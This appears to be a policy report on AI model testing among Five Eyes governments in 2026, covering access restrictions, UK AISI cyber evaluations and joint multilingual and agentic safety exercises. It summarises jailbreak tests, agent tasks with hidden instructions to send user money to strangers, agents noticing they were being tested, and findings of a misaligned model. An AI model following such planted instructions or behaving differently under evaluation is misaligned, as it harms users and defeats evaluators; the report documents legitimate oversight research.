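Canada and Australia have a bilateral memorandum, and its full text is public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is dated 5 March 2026, though Charlton said in his speech that the two sides signed in May. The two institutes may exchange information about evaluations, develop testing tools together and help staff move between the countries. The memorandum creates no legal duties and doesn't commit either side to spend anything.

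The memorandum on AI testing between Australia and Canada "does not authorise" the sharing of classified information, although the two countries have shared intelligence for seventy years. Their signals-intelligence agencies can still exchange secrets under older arrangements, and the memorandum allows for separate agreements on exchanging information. But an Australian tester can't rely on the memorandum to send a classified test question to Ottawa.

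The memorandum also protects confidential material less strictly than originator control does. Each side should keep the other's material confidential, but a side that intends to disclose something need only "seek to provide reasonable notice". If Canada gave Australia a set of private hacking tasks and the Australian government then received a legal request for them, Canada would probably get a warning but could not veto the disclosure. Both governments would be wise to agree on stricter terms before exchanging test questions that lose their value if they leak.

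It is less clear whether either country has a similar agreement with the United States. Charlton named Britain and Canada, but not the United States, when he described Australia's agreements with partner institutes. The Canadian institute's website lists the memorandum with Australia and none with the United States, but it also omits Canada's partnership with Britain, so the absence is weak evidence. Britain and Canada did announce plans in 2024 to work with US AISI on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that use AI. That research would not give Canadian testers access to American models or tests.

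Canada and Australia can also work with US CAISI through the International Network, and their intelligence agencies can receive American reports under the alliance's usual rules. An agreement between the testing bodies would still be useful because it could cover unclassified test material and results unrelated to intercepted communications. It would be less useful now than in 2024 because of the disruption at US CAISI since then.

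### New Zealand

New Zealand took part in both of the alliance's main statements on AI in 2026. The head of the GCSB's cyber-security centre signed the June warning, according to NCSC NZ, and New Zealand attended the Sydney meeting in August. Its government therefore has a say in what the alliance tells businesses and in any discussion of which models need scrutiny. But it has no civilian testing body, so it has no obvious way to check for itself which models meet any standard the ministers might choose.

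New Zealand can still use some of what its allies produce without running the models itself. If UK AISI found that a new model could break into the control systems of power stations, GCHQ could, with the developer's agreement, send the finding to the GCSB. The GCSB's cyber-security centre could then warn electricity companies and help them strengthen their defences.

A finding about biological weapons would be harder to use. The GCSB's expertise is in communications and computer networks, so officials would have to find a biologist with a security clearance who could judge how serious the result was and what to ask the British testers. New Zealand has no evaluator of its own, so it would also struggle to notice if a result was wrong or out of date. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed that a model's score can change by several points when testers alter the length of an attempt,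 and a government that has never run such a test is less likely to ask what length they used.

New Zealand's main shortage is of people whose job is to run AI tests. Test material is of little use without them, and the alliance can't supply them for long. With UK AISI's free Inspect software and an open-weight model, a few engineers in the GCSB or a university could start testing without any international agreement. For example, they could have tried public hacking tasks on the Chinese model Kimi K3 once its weights were available. The largest open-weight models need expensive processors, but a government can rent these for a short test.

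Secondments would help only if New Zealand had somewhere to use the experience afterwards. An official who spent a year at the British institute could learn how to plan an evaluation and check a model's answers, but most of the benefit would be lost if they came home to an ordinary policy job. A permanent team of even five or six people would make it much easier to use what allies offer. It could start with cyber-security, where the GCSB already has expertise and a right to receive allied intelligence.

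### Do they contribute capacity or mainly receive it?

The table sets out what is publicly known about each government's capacity.

| | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | Canadian AI Safety Institute, since 2024 | AI Safety Institute, since 2026 | None known |
| Budget | C$50 million over five years | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | None known |
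| Staff | Not stated on its website | Four teams, with no headcount in the released briefings | None known |
| Published evaluations | Joint exercises, with none of its own listed | Joint exercises, with none of its own listed | None known |
| AI testing agreements within the alliance | Britain and Australia | Britain and Canada | None known |

Canada and Australia together spend about a seventh of what Britain does. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year and Australia's A$7.5 million, which together come to about £9 million if each dollar is worth roughly 50 pence. UK AISI's budget is at least £60 million a year. The gap in testing is probably wider, because a large part of the Canadian money pays for academic research.

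These figures leave out the intelligence agencies. The Australian and Canadian agencies may supply much of what British and American testers know about some hostile groups, and New Zealand's may do the same on a smaller scale. If so, these countries already contribute to evaluations in ways that their budgets and websites don't show. But knowledge of threats is only one of the six parts of evaluation capacity, and there is no public evidence that an intelligence report from any of the three countries has shaped a particular AI test.

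As far as outsiders can observe, help with evaluation capacity goes mostly to the smaller members. Australia has hired people with British experience and expects to learn British methods. Canada was promised time on British computers. Neither country has documented access to an unreleased model that it could share with an ally. Their research on alignment and the safety of AI agents is useful, but Britain could still test models without it.

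Writing new tests may be the cheapest way for Canada and Australia to contribute more. They wouldn't need access to an unreleased model, because testers in London or Washington could run the tasks for them. In the American hacking test of o1 in 2024, the likely range for the model's true success rate was 29% to 61%. If Britain, Canada and Australia had each added 40 tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and o1 had solved the same share, that range would have narrowed to between 37% and 53%.

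Private tasks from several countries would also make it easier to tell whether a model had memorised the answers to public ones. In return for their tasks, Canada and Australia could ask for the models' scores on them. The testers could share those scores only if the developers' terms allowed it, so the two countries would do well to have that permission written into Britain's and America's agreements with the developers before testing begins.

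## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access to new models in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice acted to limit foreign access to American companies' newest AI models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until the US government had tested them. As reported, neither measure exempted Five Eyes members. By November the British testers again had early access to a new OpenAI model, but they now knew that Washington could stop such access at short notice.

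### The April test of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was keeping from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated network is probably the 32-step one that the institute was still using in May.

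Completing a long attack is much harder than completing most of it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and can't retry a step that fails. It would finish the attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real models can retry, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show how a fairly small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually gets stuck into one that often breaks in.

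The British government quickly used the result to advise business leaders, in an open letter from the science secretary and the security minister on 15 April. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming capable of work that had once required rare expertise, such as finding security weaknesses. According to the law firm Wiggin, they also cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

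Officials in Ottawa or Wellington could read that letter as easily as British companies could, so the other allies learned the main finding without any Five Eyes channel. They could not repeat the test, because no foreign government except Britain's had received the model for safety testing. To learn more, such as which kinds of flaw Mythos found most easily, they would have had to ask Britain, which could share only what its terms with Anthropic allowed.

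### A head start for American agencies

On 2 June, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days with a "covered" model before any other trusted partner receives it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". The order doesn't mention allies, so Britain had no guarantee that it would count as a trusted partner or get access before release.

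A 30-day head start could leave an ally little time. Suppose a company gives a model to the US government on the day it finishes it and plans to release it 37 days later. If the Americans use all 30 days, UK AISI has one week. By the institute's estimates, that is enough for automated tests but not for the manual work that should follow a worrying result. The company could postpone the release, but it would lose sales. The two governments could also test at the same time, since both can access a model on its developer's servers.

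The order did not immediately end Britain's access to new models. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The institute may have done most of its testing of the models before 2 June, so its access is weak evidence of how the order would work in practice.

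At the start of June, Anthropic still seemed to be choosing its own users. RUSI points out that on the day of the order, the company announced it was giving more organisations access to Mythos.

### The June suspension

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter directing it to deny all foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the government justified the ban by citing both concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might be able to exploit.

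The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the phrase about emerging and foundational technologies matches the act, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of such technologies. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain how the department could restrict access for an engineer working in San Francisco.

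Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans. One peer told the Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. If so, it had no time to check the nationality of every customer.

As reported, the letter made no exception for allies. The alliance's document markings routinely allow such exceptions, but Lutnick's directive worked more like NOFORN, the marking that bars access by all foreigners. Under it, a British tester with a high security clearance and a secure government computer had no more right to use Mythos 5 than an ordinary customer in Brazil.

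It is unclear whether UK AISI kept some access through a separate arrangement. When peers asked about the suspension, the minister described the testing the institute had already done and said the government was "in touch with the US Government" and "monitoring the situation closely". She did not mention an exemption. She might have announced one if it existed, but the government often declines to discuss the institute's access to particular models.

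Losing access after a release still matters to testers. Another peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak that had worried Washington. UK AISI would have been well placed to check a fix because it had already tested both models. If it had lost access along with everyone else, it would have had to rely on the word of the company or the American government.

The debate also showed that the institute had little power over the models it tested. A third peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed this. If the peer was right, British testers had found the same sort of problem that led Washington to act days later, but they could only report it to the company,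 while the Commerce Department could take both models off the market within hours.

That peer wanted a law allowing UK AISI to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that the government would continue to rely on each industry's regulators. Asked about Britain's dependence on American companies, she pointed to £1.6 billion of public investment in British AI, £1.1 billion of it for hardware. She argued that Britain should build leverage by making technologies that other countries can't do without. That might strengthen Britain's position in a future dispute, but it would not have helped testers who needed Mythos 5 that week.

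The suspension was still in force on 16 June, when the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide. It is unclear exactly when it ended or on what conditions. After meeting company heads at the G7 summit, President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reported that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. By September Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, and was again talking about giving foreign partners access.

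### The September request

At the start of September, UK AISI still had a close working relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes sections on two of the institute's evaluations, one of the model's alignment and one of its monitorability, or how easily a supervisor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, so the institute almost certainly had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release.

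Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. British testers, who had been given pre-launch access in June, now had to wait even after the launch while Anthropic and Washington worked out who should get access next.

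The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber-security policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

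A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. In the reported remarks, the official did not cite a July security incident at UK AISI as a reason.

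The security argument has some merit. A model that can break into well-defended networks is a weapon until the flaws it can find are fixed. But the argument is much stronger against releasing a model to the public than against giving a small group of government testers access. UK AISI might have found problems that American testers missed.

American officials may have had another, unstated concern. GCHQ reportedly obtained Mythos through UK AISI in April, so giving the institute a new model could also mean giving it to a foreign intelligence service. Even allies as close as Britain and the United States may not want each other to have a tool that can break into their unpatched systems. If this was part of their reasoning, UK AISI's ties to British intelligence made it harder for the institute to get access, but there is too little public evidence to know.

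The claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier testing, unless the policy concerned only the order of testing. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and almost certainly GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. These tests don't fit a general rule that British testers must wait until after release. They do fit the policy if American agencies had already finished testing those models, or if officials had not yet applied it to Britain.

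Unlike the June directive, the September measure was a request. The companies could formally have refused, but refusal would have been difficult for Anthropic. It had lost two models for a time that summer because the government had ordered it to cut off foreigners. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its technology. RUSI argues that a company with that label has little leverage to refuse the voluntary scheme in the June order. According to Stan, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the September request so far.

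Britain's public response was restrained. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons. In reply, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

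Britain had little to threaten the companies with because it had no law requiring access. It could appeal to Washington. Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before Politico's report, but neither side has said whether the two men discussed the institute.

Meanwhile, UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra continued to appear. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported on 29 September that the model had created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests involved no real systems. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that many others build into their own, so one successful attack can affect thousands of organisations. Such results are useful to American agencies too, because American companies rely on the same open-source software.

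### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, and that American developers could again give UK AISI new models before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the Telegraph is the only source for the reversal.

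Reuters interpreted the change as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety, noting that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This is plausible, but Reuters reported no official reason for the reversal. British lobbying, pressure from the companies or the end of a particular American review could each have caused it.

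Under the reported terms, developers may again share models with Britain but are not required to. It is unclear from the report whether the US government still expects to test each model first, or how long it can take. The report also covers only Britain. A Canadian or Australian tester who wanted an unreleased model would still need the developer's consent and, after the events of June and September, would be wise to check the US government's position.

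About 17 days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The restriction may have lasted longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by the time Politico revealed the request.

### What has UK AISI tested since October?

The best evidence that the reversal was real is a test UK AISI ran a month later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

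UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI also supplied the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Evaluators want this version most, and it is the riskiest to share. A company that expected trouble from the White House would probably not have given it to a foreign government.

The institute ran the model on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a mock network where people or models can practise attacks. Testers had planted a weak path in earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy, and its designers followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to companies. The model had to find a way in that the testers didn't know about. This is closer to a real attack, but the testers can't be sure beforehand that the range is solvable.

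| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. According to Constantin, both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and de Zoete wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

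The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 78% or higher on this network with these settings. At a rate of 78%, it would solve all 12 about one time in 20. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, since all 12 runs attacked the same one. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, which is another reason for caution about the perfect score. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so the range was not trivially easy.

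Zero Energy also provides better evidence of what Britain's intelligence agencies contribute to testing than earlier announcements did. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and the institute built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. A Five Eyes agency thus helped prepare a specific test, though for its own country's institute. If Britain shared the range with an ally, the ally would benefit from GCHQ's advice without receiving any secret report, but it would still need a model to test on the range.

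UK AISI used its access to GPT-6.2 Astra to test alignment as well as hacking, and OpenAI's system card for the model includes the alignment evaluation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes that evaluation in the heading "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)". OpenAI also rated the model's hacking capability "Critical", and the institute's results support that rating.

The date of access matters because early testing gives the developer time to fix problems before release. SecureBio, a private biosecurity non-profit, received the same model on 26 October, 22 days before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. It told OpenAI, which provided an updated version that refused every such request. The versions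 with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding concerned a backup layer, which OpenAI could strengthen before the public used the model.

UK AISI's cyber test began 15 days after SecureBio received the model. The institute may have had the model earlier for other tests, or OpenAI may have waited for American agencies to finish. If there was a queue, Britain's alliance with the United States did not put British cyber testers ahead of a private organisation.

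The table summarises UK AISI's known access to the main models of the year.

| Model | Developer | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Yes, though the company kept the model from the public |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Anthropic | Yes, according to a British minister |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Almost certainly, since the system card includes the institute's evaluations |
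| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | OpenAI | Yes |

The only model in the table that Britain is known to have missed came from Anthropic, the company with the worst relations with the Trump administration. This suggests that a developer's standing in Washington can affect what British testers receive. With so few cases, though, it could be a coincidence of timing, because Anthropic happened to launch a model while the request was in force.

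It is less certain that Anthropic has resumed giving UK AISI its new models. The October reversal would permit this, but the November test and the December results cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy in the future.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, between the test of GPT-6.2 Astra and the publication of its results, UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the government published the four-page letter that afternoon.

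In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records, they concluded, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could on the current course "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

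The institute also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These are judgements about the whole field rather than test results for one model, but their authority still depends partly on access, because an institute that had seen only public models would know less about what companies were about to release. Delays also matter more when development is faster. If a new model appears every two months, a tester who waits 30 days for each one lacks access to the latest model about half the time.

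Burnham told the committee that businesses and public bodies had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles that Britain would take into its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies: humans should be able to control AI at every level; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and everyone involved should aim to use AI for good.

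Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. This could reduce the risk of theft, since a company would not have to send an unreleased model to a foreign government's computers or open a connection to them. It would also let testers see a model while the company was still training it. But a British expert working inside Anthropic in June 2026 would still have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick's directive covered foreign nationals on American soil, including the company's own foreign staff. Embedded British testers would therefore need a promise from Washington that they could keep their access, as well as the company's permission to work there.

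## What can states outside the alliance test with its members?

States outside the Five Eyes can't expect to get access to unreleased American models through the alliance's members if Washington can cut off even British testers at short notice. They can still test with those members through the International Network, whose joint exercises have relied mostly on open-weight models and public test questions, which anyone can obtain. A state can also test an open-weight model on its own, and the best of these are now only months behind the leading closed models at hacking.

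### The International Network

Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The other six are the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. New Zealand, the remaining Five Eyes country, is not a member. The American institute founded the Network in November 2024, and members first met in San Francisco that month. They have since met alongside large AI conferences and summits. Staff from several countries work together on each joint test.

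In December 2025 the Network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and adopted its current name, abbreviated NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as Network Coordinator. The role lets Britain help shape the Network's work, but the announcement gives it no authority over other members' tests.

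The United States has helped write the Network's guidance but has done less of its testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The centre hosted the December meeting and drafted guidance that the members later built on, but it took part in neither of the joint exercises after the 2024 pilot. By November 2026 it had no leader and had stopped publishing its research, so it is unclear how much it still contributes.

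### Getting the same score in three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose two benchmarks that were already too easy to tell leading models apart. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores below.

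| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, after a first result of 89.9% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked maths examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and records and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how long the model could reason before being cut off. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the mistakes it had first recorded were faults in the test. The institutes could not have identified these faults by exchanging only their scores.

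The gap on SQuAD2.0 came instead from how each team prompted the model. The test's F1 score rewards answers that are complete and free of irrelevant material. The Americans asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones. Neither approach was a mistake, but the American score is a better guide to what a skilled user could get from the model, which matters more when the test concerns a dangerous ability.

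US AISI also ran a general-knowledge test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers wrote all their reasoning examples in English, which may have widened the gap. Members with native speakers of the other languages could write better examples.

### Do safeguards hold in other languages?

Singapore led the next exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the exercise's publication to 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The tests used up to 699 prompts per language about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.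 Members translated the prompts, and their staff judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The first scored above 80% in every language and the second above 60%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, the models' English scores were about 8 and 14 points below their best scores in another language.

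Local knowledge also changed which responses counted as failures. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid copyright test in Canada, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

Vij and colleagues also compared the human judgements with those of a third language model acting as an automated judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on no more than 5%. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, when one user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair, the model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but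 also explained what the test would need.

Such errors make a model look safer than it is. They can also mislead governments that compare results. Two institutes using the same judge may agree only because it made the same mistakes for both. The human ratings had limits too, since most languages had few annotators and the results came from a single run.

### Testing agents

The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives 17 July 2025 as the publication date of the third exercise, on AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking.

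*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks for AI agents in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could do no real damage. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored that instruction and did the original job.

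| Pass rate | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring language | 33% | 14% |
| Average of all languages | 46% | 23% |
| Highest-scoring language | 57% | 35% |

In English, the two models together passed about 40% of the time. These rates are much lower than those in the earlier exercise, but the agents didn't necessarily do harm every time they failed. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents made execution errors on about 30% of harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore pass more often without having better safeguards. It might also do more damage on the harmful tasks.

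The closed model's scores were spread over 24 points across the languages. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone would typically spread nine such scores over no more than about 12 points. Language therefore probably made some difference, but the quality of the translations may have too, and small gaps between languages could be due to chance.

The two automated judges did worse at judging agents than chatbots. One disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%. Both were more lenient in most languages, though not in Mandarin. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, humans counted it as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it. The agents' behaviour may also have been unrealistic. In at least seven English cases they seemed to notice they were in a simulation.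 One invented an identity for an American social security application and advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

The hacking part of the exercise most resembled the alliance's own testing. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that staff from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench, the public benchmark US AISI had used in 2024, and on a second public set called Intercode. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records. Raising the amount of text a model could process per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the virtual computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

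### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on, such as reporting uncertainty and checking results for errors. UK AISI promised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that Britain would lead work on fuller guidance later that year. The members completed the guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to run existing tests well. Testers should use one set of questions to improve their prompts and another for the final score, or they may fit the prompts to the test. They should record whether safeguards were on and check automated judges against a sample of human ratings. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case they are running a faulty copy of the model. This last check is particularly useful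 to a state that hosts an open-weight model itself.

NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, but notes that the number of questions usually matters more than the percentages. The split works poorly for small tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, and a score based on 10 tasks has about twice the standard error of one based on all 40.

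The guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests, agents, uplift studies, or how to write new tests or interpret results. It would help a new institute run a public benchmark properly, but it covers little of what evaluators need for national security work. UK AISI says the members plan to turn to agents next. France's testing body, INESIA, has separately advised evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether a more thorough evaluation is worthwhile.

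### How do the exercises compare with the tests of 2024?

The table compares the three Network exercises with the American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

| | US-UK tests of 2024 | Network exercises of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model already public? | No | Yes for the named models, and probably for the anonymous ones |
| Could testers switch off safeguards? | Partly, since o1 came without some of its protections | Possible with open-weight models, but not reported |
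| Was the test material private? | Some of the British material was | Mostly public benchmarks and translations of them |
| Did the tests cover national security threats? | Yes, biology and hacking | Only hacking, using public tasks |
| Could the results change a release? | Yes, though no change is known | No, if the models were already public |

Alliance membership does not explain which countries took part in which kind of test. Canada and Australia worked on the Network exercises alongside Kenya and Japan, and none of the four has documented access to an unreleased model. Canada and Australia may get better information about threats through their intelligence ties, but the exercises did not depend on it.

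The states outside the alliance gained practical experience as well as shared methods. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. France tried different instructions for the automated judge on a model it hosted itself. South Korea ran one model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Such work trains people who can later run their own tests. Australia used this work in a similar way, drawing on CSIRO, a university and private groups before it had an institute.

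Britain and its allies gained too, especially from the language work. A criminal in London can type a prompt in Korean or use a translation program, so weaknesses in a model's safeguards in Korean also affect Britain. Finding such weaknesses requires Korean speakers who understand how models are tested, and the Network provides them.

The exercises did not give the outside states access to unreleased models, closed models with their safeguards off, private British hacking tasks, or intelligence about who might misuse a model. The states also got no early warning of new capabilities, which is the main benefit of testing before release.

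### What can a state test alone?

Open-weight models let any state do some of this testing without the Network. UK AISI measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks.

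A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, the top American models averaged 76.2% on real browser flaws, more than twice Kimi K3's score (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Kimi K3's successor did much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the new model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks and that the gap has "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates a slightly larger gap, using a different index and an earlier leading model, GLM-5.3.

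In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two models, one of which was Mythos 5. By November any government could download a model that showed comparable hacking ability on these tests. The restriction therefore delayed foreign testers' access to that level of capability by about five months.

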